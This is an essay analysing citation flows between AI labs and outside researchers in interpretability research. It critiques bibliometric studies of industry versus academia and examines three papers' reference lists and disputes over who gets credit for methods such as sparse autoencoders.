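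Most respondents thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without interpretability research. Those who worked on interpretability, read more of it or used its concepts more often gave it less credit. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better, or may be thinking of the average paper while outsiders have read only the famous ones.

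Opinions also varied by area. In the survey, 72% called interpretability very important for research on bias, and 63% said the same for reasoning. For engineering large language models, the area closest to the labs' main business, 31% called it unimportant, the highest share among the survey's five areas.

The survey and the citation graph also point to somewhat different papers. Of the 29 papers that came up more than once when respondents listed work that had influenced them, about 17% were on mechanistic interpretability. That topic is not among the most common themes of the 50 most cited interpretability papers in the graph. Some respondents also named blog posts. A ranking by ACL and EMNLP citations may therefore understate the part of the field in which labs are most active.

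### Why the results do not describe labs

Mosbach and colleagues' citation graph stores each paper's title, abstract and venue, but no affiliations. They mention two ideas from 2021 that changed how researchers picture language models. Geva and other outside researchers proposed that certain layers act like a key-value memory, and Anthropic proposed that a model's components read from and write to a shared "residual stream". The study classes both as interpretability research, without separating lab work from outside work. Its survey included 27 industry researchers, but the published results compare respondents by whether they work on interpretability, not by employer.

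Mosbach and colleagues released their code and data, so someone could add affiliations, but we would still learn little about mechanistic interpretability. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 the mechanistic community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops, and when its members turned to academic conferences they preferred machine-learning ones. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their starting set leaves out those conferences, along with lab web articles and forum posts. They think their 477 papers represent interpretability within NLP well enough, which seems right.

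The same percentages may not hold at machine-learning conferences. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares citations among the NLP, machine-learning and computer-vision communities from 2015 to 2024. Compared with random citation, each community cited its own papers 2.1 to 2.7 times as often, and each pair of communities cited each other less often. NLP was the most isolated of the three. Saphra had earlier found a similar distance at ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, where more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any one of the ACL conferences.

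The starting set also ends in 2023, before most of the follow-up work on sparse autoencoders. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that the total number of papers accepted at ACL and four machine-learning and vision conferences rose from 12,121 in 2023 to 19,800 in 2025, and that the number with a keyword containing "language model" rose from 944 to 3,720. It doesn't count citations, so its figures can't show whether interpretability kept its share of attention as AI research grew.

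### Earlier and later studies of explainability

Explainable AI (XAI) is an older and broader field that overlaps with interpretability. It covers any attempt to explain an AI system's outputs, including research by psychologists, lawyers and doctors on what makes an explanation useful. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collects 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022. Jacovi first searched for papers whose title or abstract matched at least two keywords from a list, then added papers through curated reading lists and citations. The first search would have missed a mechanistic interpretability paper whose title and abstract contained only one listed keyword, "interpretability".

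Jacovi compared citations between pairs of disciplines. Computer-science papers on explainability cited psychology papers on it more often than the reverse, while medical papers cited computer science far more than they were cited by it. Raw counts are useful here even when the groups differ in size. If reference lists were equally long and nobody had a preference, two groups would cite each other equally often, because the larger group would make more references but the smaller group would have fewer papers to cite. Unequal counts therefore suggest a real difference in how the groups cite, unless one group's papers are older. In the invented field of the previous section, labs and outside researchers would each cite the other 2,700 times under these assumptions, instead of 1,800 and 8,100 times.

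The collection also shows that computer scientists' citations to law and philosophy were concentrated on a few works. "Accountable Algorithms" received 44.4% of their citations to legal papers on explainability, and ten works received 32% of their citations to philosophy.

*Multiplex coupling* (2026), a more recent map based on a different database, covers 3,629 journal articles published from 2017 to 2025 with "explainable AI" or a similar phrase in the title. It groups them partly by the references they share. One group draws on LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an output without examining the model's internals. The largest draws on surveys, conceptual papers and social-science work on explanation. Others form around uses such as reading chest X-rays. The map omits conference papers, which make up much of AI researchers' published work, and its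 groups reflect technique and application, not employer.

### The missing count

Some of the data needed to count citations between labs and outside researchers already exists. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a database of mechanistic interpretability research drawn from OpenAlex, along with some research blogs that academic databases do not index. The database is meant to help an AI system retrieve relevant findings, but OpenAlex also records institutions and reference lists, so someone could use the same papers to count citations between the two groups. Gnewuch and Ruas have already made a broadly similar comparison for industry-funded papers across AI as a whole.

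A keyword search would not be enough to choose the papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports only 23 publications in 2024 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning", far fewer than the field produced, while searches on the broader phrase returned mostly medical papers about biological mechanisms.

Two groups that compile datasets of AI safety papers, where interpretability is one of the largest topics, have considered studying citations. One lists as future work a check on whether papers from known safety organisations cite independent ones. The other, which was mapping co-authorship, decided against adding citations. It could not find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints, and it thought citations were much harder to interpret than co-authorship.

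## Citations between industry and academia across AI

There is no count of citations between AI labs and outside interpretability researchers, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of AI research as a whole. Most of these compare universities with the broader technology industry, which includes companies such as Siemens and Samsung that are not AI labs. They generally find that papers with company authors or company funding receive more citations on average. Their findings differ on whether companies mainly cite one another and whether companies originate the ideas that attract the citations.

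### Early studies of Big Tech

In 2023, Michael Färber and Lazaros Tampakis compared the popularity of AI papers, measured by citations and an attention score, with their authors' company ties. In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023), Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues describe the findings as showing that the private sector dominates AI research, and set out to test that view with a finer measure of influence.

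One study sorted 166,455 AI papers, none later than 2020, into academic, Big Tech and mixed papers. Nearly 98% were academic, a category that included government institutes and nonprofits, and about 0.5% had only Big Tech authors. Mixed papers were the least likely to go uncited within the collection, at 54%, compared with 61% of Big Tech papers and 65% of academic ones. Among papers that were cited, there was no statistically significant difference between mixed and Big Tech papers, but academic papers had fewer citations than either.

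Giziński and colleagues also followed ideas from paper to paper, using phrases in abstracts as a stand-in for ideas. Their main tool was the sticking factor:

Sticking factor = papers that use a phrase and cite an earlier paper using it ÷ all papers that cite an earlier paper using it

If 50 papers cite earlier work with "sparse autoencoder" in the abstract and 20 of them use the phrase in their own abstracts, the phrase's sticking factor is 0.4. The researchers calculated this factor separately according to who wrote the cited paper. Averaged over all phrases, it did not differ significantly between academia and Big Tech, and they concluded that claims of Big Tech domination are too simple. But when they compared the same phrases in both groups, phrases stuck most often when the cited paper came from Big Tech and least often when it came from academia.

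The matched comparison is more relevant here, because it holds the idea constant. It suggests that an idea spreads further when a big company writes about it, whoever had the idea first. Someone could repeat the comparison for interpretability using phrases such as "sparse autoencoder" or "circuit".

### Papers that companies fund

Gnewuch and Ruas (December 2025) collected 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences on AI, machine learning, computer vision, language processing and web search. The papers contain about 1.8 million references and have received about 2.3 million citations. Gnewuch and Ruas describe the collection as covering 1998 to 2022, but their table of citation counts gives the same total for the last five years alone, so most of the results probably describe 2018 to 2022.

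They grouped papers by the funders that Scopus, a commercial database, had extracted from the acknowledgements. A paper whose authors left out a grant therefore counts as unfunded. Many papers written entirely by company staff probably do too, since the staff have little reason to list their employer as a funder.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
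| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

Company-funded papers grew from 4% of the total in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Other AI papers cited them more over the same years. Their Citation Preference Ratio, which compares a group's citations with its share of papers, had passed 1 by 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, although theirs had been falling since 2019. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where unfunded papers have by far the fewest citations, and Gnewuch and Ruas do not explain the discrepancy. They attribute part of the growing preference for company-funded work to tools such as PyTorch, which researchers cite because they use them.

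The paper's summary reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. The 4,801 company-funded papers have an h5-index of 570, which gives 12%.

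This calculation sets a different threshold for each group. A company-funded paper counts as highly cited with 570 citations, while a publicly funded one needs 893. The percentage also falls as a group gets bigger, even if the spread of citations stays the same. For example, if ten papers have 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 citations, five of them have at least 5 citations, so the index is 5, or 50% of the group. Four such groups combined have 40 papers, but their index is only 8, or 20%.

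There were five times as many publicly funded papers as company-funded ones. If the index grows with the square root of a group's size, a reasonable rough rule for citations, size alone would make the company-funded percentage 2.3 times the publicly funded one. The reported gap is about 3.3 times. Company-funded papers were still cited more, with a median of 86 against 44, but a twofold difference is a fairer summary.

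Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and concluded that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. But the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is about 1.8% here. It is also unclear how they got 0.133, because they attribute it to Levene's test, which checks whether groups have equal spread and does not produce a correlation. If the correlation is right, funding type is a very weak predictor of how many citations a paper will get. This is compatible with the difference in medians, because citations vary enormously within each group.

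In 2022, on average only 15% of a company-funded paper's references were to other company-funded papers. Yet the study's abstract describes company-funded research as citing predominantly other company-funded work, and its title refers to the "greater insularity" of such research.

The insularity finding depends on outgoing relative citational prominence, which compares a group's reference share with the average for all groups. Company-funded papers scored 2 percentage points for citing other company-funded papers, which means their share of such references was 3 points above the mean of the other two groups. But publicly funded papers and unfunded papers both scored higher for citing their own groups, so company-funded research was the least insular of the three by the study's own measure.

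That does not prove that publicly funded researchers are more inward-looking, because the measure gives large groups higher scores. Suppose three groups write 10%, 50% and 40% of the papers, close to the proportions in the study. Each cites its own papers 1.25 times as often as their numbers would predict, and divides its remaining references between the other two groups in proportion to size. Their scores would be about 3, 12 and 10 points, although all three have the same preference for their own work.

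Between 2018 and 2022, the average share of references going to company-funded papers grew by 41% in company-funded papers, 44% in publicly funded papers and 39% in unfunded ones. These similar increases look like growing reach for company-funded research and give little sign that it is becoming more insular. The third claim in the title, a larger bias towards recent work, rests on a difference of about three months in the average age of the papers cited.

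Liang and colleagues, who sorted AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by their authors' affiliations, came to a different view of who is insular. They found that all-industry teams favoured one another's papers, forming what they call an "industry bubble", while academic teams did so much less. Their score for industry teams has this form:

Excess self-citation = (industry's reference share to industry − everyone's share to industry) − (industry's share to academia − everyone's share to academia)

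This measure has the opposite fault, because it makes the group that makes fewer references look more insular. In the invented field used earlier, labs send 40% of their references to labs and outside researchers send 30%, while the figure for everyone together is 31%. The labs score (40 − 31) − (60 − 69), or 18 points, and the outside researchers score (70 − 69) − (30 − 31), or 2 points. Outside researchers score lower because they make nine-tenths of the references, so the overall average is close to their own. If labs made nine-tenths of the references and both groups kept the same habits, the scores would swap. Academic teams publish most AI research, so this measure would show an industry bubble even if both sides favoured their own work equally.

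### Papers that companies write

The study by Strauss and colleagues is more useful for learning about individual labs because it names them. They compared generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six leading American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The full collection has 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They had to add Anthropic's papers themselves because OpenAlex had none. They published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access* in 2026.

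After fractional counting, the companies had 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, a mean of 78. The universities had 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations, a mean of 22. (An appendix gives somewhat lower fractional totals, 1,272 and 3,140 papers, without explaining the difference.)

| Institution | Papers | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
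| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Highest university (Washington) | 433 | 30 |
| Lowest university (New York) | 411 | 17 |

Average citation counts vary widely between companies. Microsoft's is barely higher than the University of Washington's, while OpenAI's is almost four times Google DeepMind's. DeepMind wrote nearly two-thirds of the company papers, so the company average of 78 mostly reflects DeepMind's work.

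Part of the gap probably comes from selection. OpenAI and Anthropic each contribute about 60 papers, gathered from their own websites, where companies post the research they want people to see. The university papers come from a keyword search, which includes students' first workshop papers as well as landmark results. A lab that publishes only its best work will have a high mean even if its researchers are no better than a university's. The age of the papers may also contribute, since DeepMind's output dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024 and its papers have probably had longer to collect citations than those of institutions that kept up their output.

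Strauss and colleagues checked whether companies simply work on more popular topics. After adjusting for topic, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. That check did not adjust for publication date, team size or author seniority, but Liang and colleagues adjusted for all three in their older data. Their model used the logarithm of each paper's citations after three years, which stops a few famous papers from dominating the result. All-industry papers led all-academic papers by 0.26 on that scale before adjustment and by 0.18 after it. If the logarithms are natural, the lead fell from about 30% more citations to about 20%. Both leads are far smaller than the 3.5-to-1 ratio between 78 and 22, though the two studies cover different years and companies.

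Few figures cover interpretability specifically. Strauss and colleagues selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and used a language model to sort them into eight topics by title and abstract. The interpretability and transparency topic covers methods for explaining a model's behaviour. Their charts appear to rank the companies' topics by size, with interpretability fourth of eight in both papers and citations, behind testing and alignment. Strauss and colleagues do not compare citation rates for interpretability papers from companies and universities.

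Each paper could have only one topic, and deception by models belongs under alignment, so a study that examines a model's internals to detect deception could have gone under either alignment or interpretability. The keyword search would also have missed most interpretability research on image models.

Strauss and colleagues caution that citation counts do not measure originality, and that academia may often supply the basic concepts that companies then refine and apply. They give neural networks, reinforcement learning and transformers as examples. They do not test this judgement, and transformers are a doubtful example because Liang and colleagues list them among the breakthroughs that mostly originated in industry.

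### Disruption and novelty

Some researchers have tried to measure originality with the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. It depends on whether later authors cite a paper together with the earlier work it built on, or cite the paper alone:

Disruption index = (papers citing only the new paper − papers citing it together with its references) ÷ all papers citing the new paper, its references or both

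Suppose a lab publishes a paper on sparse autoencoders that cites two older papers on sparse coding. Over the next five years, 6 papers cite the lab paper but neither older paper, 2 cite the lab paper and at least one older paper, and 4 cite only the older papers. The index is (6 − 2) ÷ 12, or 0.33. It ranges from 1, when all the later papers cite the new paper without its references, to −1, when they all cite it along with at least one of its references. A positive score is supposed to indicate that the paper replaced earlier work, and a negative score that it consolidated that work.

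A paper's disruption index can fall as it gains citations. If 20 more papers cite the lab paper along with the older work, its citations rise from 8 to 28, but its index drops to (6 − 22) ÷ 32, or −0.5.

In August 2026, Chow and Poon's *Visibility Is Not Disruption* compared industry and academia across 399,881 AI articles and preprints in OpenAlex, published from 2010 to 2021. They ranked papers within each year and estimated how likely each kind of team was to reach the top tenth, after statistical adjustment.

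| Authors | Chance of being in the top tenth for citations | Chance of being in the top tenth for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Mixed | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Industry only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

Chow and Poon found that industry papers were twice as likely as academic ones to be among the most cited, but less likely to be among the most disruptive. They did the work as a final-year undergraduate project at the University of Hong Kong, whose library published it as a blog post. They warn that the disruption index does not directly measure quality or novelty, that the results are associations, and that OpenAlex contains only indexed work. The post does not list the adjustments, though the students have released their data.

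If all teams were equally disruptive, every figure in the last column would be about 10%. The academic figure is barely above that, so the main thing to explain is why the industry figure is lower. Part of the gap may come from how the index treats rarely cited papers. A paper gets the maximum score of 1 if its only citation comes from a paper that cites none of its references, and no other paper cites those references in the period. The post does not mention a minimum number of citations. Academic papers have fewer citations on average, so some of their lead may come from papers that were hardly cited.

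Liang and colleagues found the reverse, with industry papers scoring 42% higher than academic papers on average for disruption. Their evidence is weaker than they report, because their t-statistic of 2.75 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, not below 0.001. A percentage difference also makes little sense on a scale with both negative and positive scores. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the subject, lists a study of 41 million papers in which fewer than 20% of those from 2020 scored above zero. If academic papers averaged 0.010 and industry papers 0.014, industry papers would score 40% higher, but the difference would hardly matter.

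Another problem with using the index in interpretability is that it gives a paper a higher score when later authors don't cite its predecessors, and academics complain that the newer mechanistic papers leave them out. If the six authors who cited only the lab's paper on sparse autoencoders had never heard of sparse coding, the lab would get a high score for originality because its readers didn't know where the idea came from.

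Liang and colleagues also used a measure of novelty that does not depend on later authors. It scores how unusual the combinations of publication venues in a paper's reference list are. A paper that cites both a radiology journal and a machine-learning conference would tend to score higher than one that cites two machine-learning conferences. In 2020 the median score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of industry teams, and academic teams still led after adjustment for subfield, team size and seniority. This is better evidence that academics bring in ideas from more distant fields, at least up to 2020. The measure may not transfer well to mechanistic interpretability, where many relevant references are preprints, web articles and forum posts, and the venue gives little indication of the field an idea came from.

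Researchers move between industry and academia, which complicates any comparison. The same inventory summarises a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and others, which followed 143,000 AI researchers from 2000 to 2021. The longer researchers stayed in industry, the less cited, disruptive and novel their published work became. If industry papers still get more citations on average, companies may be hiring researchers who were already prominent. Part of the decline may also be due to companies choosing not to publish some work.

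### What carries over to interpretability

Lab papers on interpretability probably get more citations each than outside papers. Although researchers who studied AI as a whole used different databases, periods and definitions of industry, nearly all found that papers with company involvement were cited more. Anthropic, the lab most associated with mechanistic interpretability, had a mean of 131 citations per paper in the data of Strauss and colleagues, though this covers all its research, not just interpretability.

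The overall advantage doesn't show how large the advantage is for interpretability papers, because interpretability is too small a part of AI research to affect the averages much. Suppose 50 of the companies' 1,527 papers were about interpretability. The companies' overall mean of 78 citations could result from those 50 having 10 citations each and the others averaging 81, or from the 50 having 150 each and the others averaging 76.

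The groups don't match either. Gnewuch and Ruas would count a fellow who thanks the Anthropic Fellows Program for funding as company-funded, and a researcher with a grant from a charity as publicly funded. Strauss and colleagues leave out nonprofits, start-ups, unaffiliated researchers and all but six universities. Their dataset is the only one of these that extends past 2022, so only it includes the rush of work on sparse autoencoders that followed Anthropic's 2023 results. Gnewuch and Ruas leave out NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, because their copy of Scopus lacked it.

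Even a perfect count of citations to labs' interpretability papers would not show who had the ideas. A study based on affiliations would treat natural language autoencoders, which a fellow invented, the same as a method that lab staff invented alone. The reference lists of the labs' own papers are a better source, since they include the outside work that lab researchers acknowledge using.

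## What interpretability papers cite, and what they leave out

Reference lists can show what work lab and outside researchers cite from each other. Three recent papers, two from labs and one from outside, have lists short enough to sort by hand. They are too few to represent the field, but they show the problems a proper count would have to deal with.

### Three reference lists

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives text as chunks called tokens and can't see where a line ends, so it has to count characters. They found that the model stores the count as a position along a curve in its activations. All seven authors work at Anthropic, and the paper has 79 references.

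In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, all from OpenAI, trained small models in which almost every connection has a strength of zero. For simple tasks, these models' circuits (the parts that carry out a particular task) were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The paper's reference list has 71 entries, including one duplicate.

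In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues, of Stanford University and the nonprofit Transluce, automated the slow job of working out what each part of a circuit does. The paper's reference list has 42 entries.

Reference lists do not give affiliations, so sorting the cited papers requires knowing where their authors worked when each paper first appeared. The table below separates lab-only, mixed and outside papers, with all of Google counted as a lab, not only Google DeepMind. It covers any paper about how artificial neural networks work, and leaves out neuroscience, general machine learning, safety policy and tests of behaviour.

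| Citing paper | Interpretability references | Lab | Mixed | Outside | Lab share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues (Anthropic) | 70 | 15 | 5 | 50 | 21% |
| Gao and colleagues (OpenAI) | 39 | 13 | 5 | 21 | 33% |
| Arora and colleagues (outside) | 36 | 8 | 5 | 23 | 22% |

Some of these placements are judgement calls, because a few academics also hold posts at Google and several people joined Google DeepMind at about the time their 2023 papers came out. Perhaps five of the outside papers in the longest list could count as mixed, and fewer in the others. The counts in the lab column might change by only one or two.

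All three papers cite outside work more often than lab work, and lab work makes up almost the same share of citations in the Anthropic paper as in the outside one. This is some evidence against the idea that labs read only each other. We can't tell whether a 21% lab share is high, because nobody has counted what share of interpretability papers labs write. If labs write 10% of them, all three papers cite labs disproportionately often.

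Of the 15 lab papers that Gurnee and colleagues cite, 14 are self-citations, meaning they share an author with the citing paper, and Chris Olah is an author of 13. Three of Olah's are OpenAI papers, so the lab references partly reflect one researcher's career. Six of the mixed and outside references are also self-citations, because Wes Gurnee wrote them while at MIT.

If we exclude references that share an author with the citing paper, the lab share falls to 1 in 50 for Gurnee and colleagues, barely changes for Gao and colleagues, at 12 in 38, and rises to 8 in 30 for Arora and colleagues. The two lab papers then differ from each other far more than the OpenAI paper differs from the outside one.

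The OpenAI paper also cites its competitors heavily. Of its 13 lab references, seven are to Anthropic, five to Google and one to OpenAI. A study that grouped the labs together would count these as labs citing labs, though they also show one company learning from others.

### What the references are for

Mosbach and colleagues used software to label the purposes of citations. With only three papers, one can read the sentences around each reference instead. The software's three labels (background, method and comparison) fit most citations, and a fourth, courtesy towards related work, fits most of the rest.

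Gurnee and colleagues name five sources for their methods. They rely on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal features that led to an output. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version they use, which replaces parts of the model with transcoders and then traces the steps through this substitute. Transcoders are trained to imitate the parts they replace, using features that are easier to read.

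Three of the five sources are Anthropic papers. Another is from Fudan University, and the last is a 2024 paper on transcoders by two doctoral students and Neel Nanda. Labs supplied 60% of the methods but only 21% of the references, so outside influence on this paper looks larger in the full reference list than in the methods.

Arora and colleagues borrow from earlier work at nearly every step. They find the important neurons with a procedure from their own earlier work, which uses RelP, a technique Nanda co-developed, and they score neurons following *Circuit Tracing*. To describe the neurons, they extend a method OpenAI researchers published in 2023, in which one language model proposes a description and another tries to predict from it how the neurons will respond. They then test their system on a question Anthropic researchers had analysed by hand, which asks for the capital of the state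 containing Dallas.

The OpenAI paper shows clear influence in the other direction, from outside researchers to a lab. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues remove parts of the model until only those needed for the task remain, which they describe as similar to a 2021 method by Cao, Sanh and Rush. The OpenAI version switches each part fully on or off, while the earlier method used a smooth approximation.

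References to methods are stronger evidence of influence because the work would have been different without them. Readers can check the dependence by comparing the equations or the code. Gurnee and colleagues also report trying to do without the method. They first used two common techniques, probing and patching, without looking at the attribution graph, and "did not make much progress". They think they would probably not have understood the mechanism without the features that the method found. This kind of evidence is rare because few papers describe failed attempts.

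Authors usually cite the version of a method they used and not where it came from, so a reference can still credit the wrong source. RelP belongs to a family of techniques called layerwise relevance propagation, which academics developed to find the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. Arora and colleagues mention the family but cite only the 2025 version, so a count of direct citations would give the older academic work no credit.

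Gao and colleagues cite two earlier approaches to explain why theirs is needed. They say that one, from an academic group, produces circuits with thousands of nodes, and that the other, *Circuit Tracing*, doesn't fully explain how a model decides which earlier words to attend to. These citations show that they knew the earlier work and wanted to improve on it, so it influenced the problem they chose.

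A paper can also cite a lab's work to challenge it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines two claims that it attributes to Anthropic, that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features and that researchers can use them to steer models. The researchers had no access to the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model in one of the Anthropic papers, so they had to assume that results from other models would carry over. A citation count would add these references to Anthropic's total like any others, though they do show that Anthropic set the question, even if its claims turn out to be wrong.

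*Unboxing the Black Box*, a review by two researchers at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, takes its central comparison from Olah, who likened studying a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. It also draws on philosophers' accounts of what a mechanism is, which none of the other three papers cites. Background sources like these can shape how a whole paper frames its subject, but a reference list can't show whether they did or were added later.

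**Courtesy.** Gurnee and colleagues cite nine papers in a single sentence about the geometry of things like grammar, truth and refusal. None of their experiments depends on these papers. Such a sentence is useful because it tells readers about related work and credits it, but it is weak evidence that the nine papers influenced the result. Courtesy citations are hard to tell apart from background citations, since only the authors know why they included a paper.

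### The dispute over missing citations

References that an author should have included don't appear in any count. In 2023 and 2024, academics who study language models complained publicly that mechanistic researchers were leaving out their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected the complaints, most of them social media posts:

- Yonatan Belinkov, of the Technion in Israel, welcomed a paper on reading and controlling models' internal states but objected that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines.
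- Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a small classifier to test whether a model's activations contain some piece of information, and academics had done it for years.
- Yoav Artzi said that one result resembled an example in a 2014 paper and was probably not new.
- Michael Saxon complained of people who study language models without engaging with the literature of the ACL conferences.

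Saphra and Wiegreffe add an example of misplaced credit. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda attributed it to a paper published that year, but two other groups had used it in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that language researchers had published on sparse encoding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, since at least 2018.

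Much of this dispute was between two research communities rather than between academics and labs, and the mechanistic community included many outside researchers. The paper that Belinkov criticised was by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others who did not work at a lab. The 2022 paper that got the credit for activation patching also came from academics. A table of lab and outside papers would therefore miss many of the omissions that people complained about.

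The evidence is limited because Saphra and Wiegreffe quote complaints without counting how often papers leave out relevant work. They also belong to the academic side, though they credit the mechanistic community with the field's popularity. The three reference lists offer a rough check. The complaint was about interpretability research on language models from before 2021, when Anthropic's first papers on the subject appeared. Gurnee and colleagues cite five of these earlier papers, Arora and colleagues cite two, and Gao and colleagues cite none.

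That is 7 of 145 references, which seems low for a literature that academics describe as large. The Anthropic paper has the most, with five, including a standard survey of research on BERT (an early language model) and a well-known Stanford paper on how models represent grammar. The OpenAI paper cites work on removing connections from networks that goes back to 1990, so it does not neglect old research in general, but its topic grew out of different earlier work.

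One of mechanistic researchers' three main answers to the criticism, according to *Unboxing the Black Box*, was that their detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight than earlier work. That would justify doing new research, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe also dispute that the two are different, since they regard mechanistic work on language as a direct continuation of what academics were already doing.

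The second answer is that mechanistic researchers published on blogs and forums that many academics didn't know about. Some people in the AI safety community opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. The separate venues better explain why academics overlooked mechanistic work than why mechanistic researchers overlooked academic work, because anyone could have searched the conference papers.

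The third answer, independent discovery, is the most persuasive. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" while studying image models, to distinguish the approach from methods that highlight important pixels. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new to research on image models. When researchers who used it moved to language models from 2021, they brought their own methods into a field where similar ones already existed. They could easily have reinvented some techniques in good faith. That would excuse a first paper for not citing earlier work, but once someone points out a precedent, later papers ought to cite it.

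The communities have since moved closer together. By 2024, the ACL had dropped restrictions on preprints that, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, had helped to keep mechanistic researchers away from its conferences. In 2025, BlackboxNLP, the language researchers' main workshop on interpretability, published a software library that two Anthropic researchers had co-written for Anthropic's circuit tracing. Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Goodfire and Anthropic jointly organised.

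By November 2026, Saphra was an author of the survey by Barez and colleagues. They write that scattered research communities increasingly came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability", and they connect recent methods to much older work, including 1990s attempts to extract simple sets of rules from neural networks. There is also a small sign that citation habits may be changing. Arora and colleagues made the correction critics had asked for by crediting one of the 2020 papers on activation patching alongside the 2022 paper that had received the credit.

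### Who invented sparse autoencoders for language models?

Even complete reference lists would not always show who influenced whom. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four other outside researchers published a paper showing that sparse autoencoders could find readable features in language models. Anthropic published a paper on the same idea in October. The papers came out weeks apart, so neither group could have done its project in response to the other's paper.

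The groups had still been reading some of the same things. In September 2022, Anthropic published a study of superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Later that year, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues, all outside researchers, posted early results on a public forum, titled "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders". Sharkey later co-wrote the Cunningham paper.

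Anthropic's study probably influenced how the outside researchers described the problem, since their title uses the study's term. The forum post may have influenced Anthropic's choice of solution, or Anthropic may have reached it from older public research on sparse coding. Both explanations fit the reference lists. A 2023 paper's citation of the forum post shows that its authors knew of the post when they finished writing, but they may have learned of it before the project or in its last week. Dated notes, code histories or the researchers' recollections could narrow down the timing.

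Later authors have not agreed on whom to cite:

- Gao and colleagues cite the Anthropic paper and the 2022 forum post, but not the Cunningham paper.
- Arora and colleagues cite the Cunningham paper, for its way of describing features automatically, but not the Anthropic one.
- Gurnee and colleagues cite none of the three, although their study relies on a later version of the technique.
- *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, cites both 2023 papers side by side.

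A count based on the OpenAI paper would credit the 2023 work to Anthropic, and one based on the Stanford and Transluce paper would credit it to outside researchers. With enough citing papers the totals would stabilize, but they would measure which paper people preferred to cite rather than who influenced whom.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* cites the Cunningham paper as "Huben et al., 2024", after another of its authors, while other papers cite it as Cunningham et al., 2023 or 2024. A database that fails to match these entries would split the paper's citations. The duplicate in the OpenAI list has a similar cause, since the list includes one paper as a 2024 preprint and again under 2025.

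The two sides also soon overlapped. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first posted on Anthropic's website in 2024, applies sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and lists Cunningham as an author. It credits both other groups and Anthropic's earlier work for the technique. By then, when an Anthropic paper cited the 2023 outside paper, the lab could be acknowledging outside work or a researcher could be citing their own.

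### Prestige

The sociologist of science Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of well-known scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Labs are well known, so some of the attention their papers receive may be due to the lab's name. This effect is hard to separate from the quality and usefulness of the work.

Five works appear in all three reference lists: Anthropic's three 2025 papers on tracing circuits, the paper on transcoders, and an outside study of how a small model chooses the right name to finish a sentence. Labs account for three of the five shared works but only about a quarter of all the references, as would be expected if a few lab papers had become standard citations.

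The Fudan University paper appeared in May 2024, ten months before *Circuit Tracing*, and also described a way to find circuits from features automatically. Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, credit it as one of three sources for attribution graphs. Arora and colleagues, who are outside researchers, cite it in their literature review as one of eleven papers in a single bracket, but return to *Circuit Tracing* throughout. Prestige may explain the difference, but they also had good reason to discuss *Circuit Tracing* more, because they follow it in scoring neurons and test their system on one of its examples. Separating the two explanations would require finding pairs of similar papers, one from a lab and one from outside, and checking whether later authors used both in the same way.

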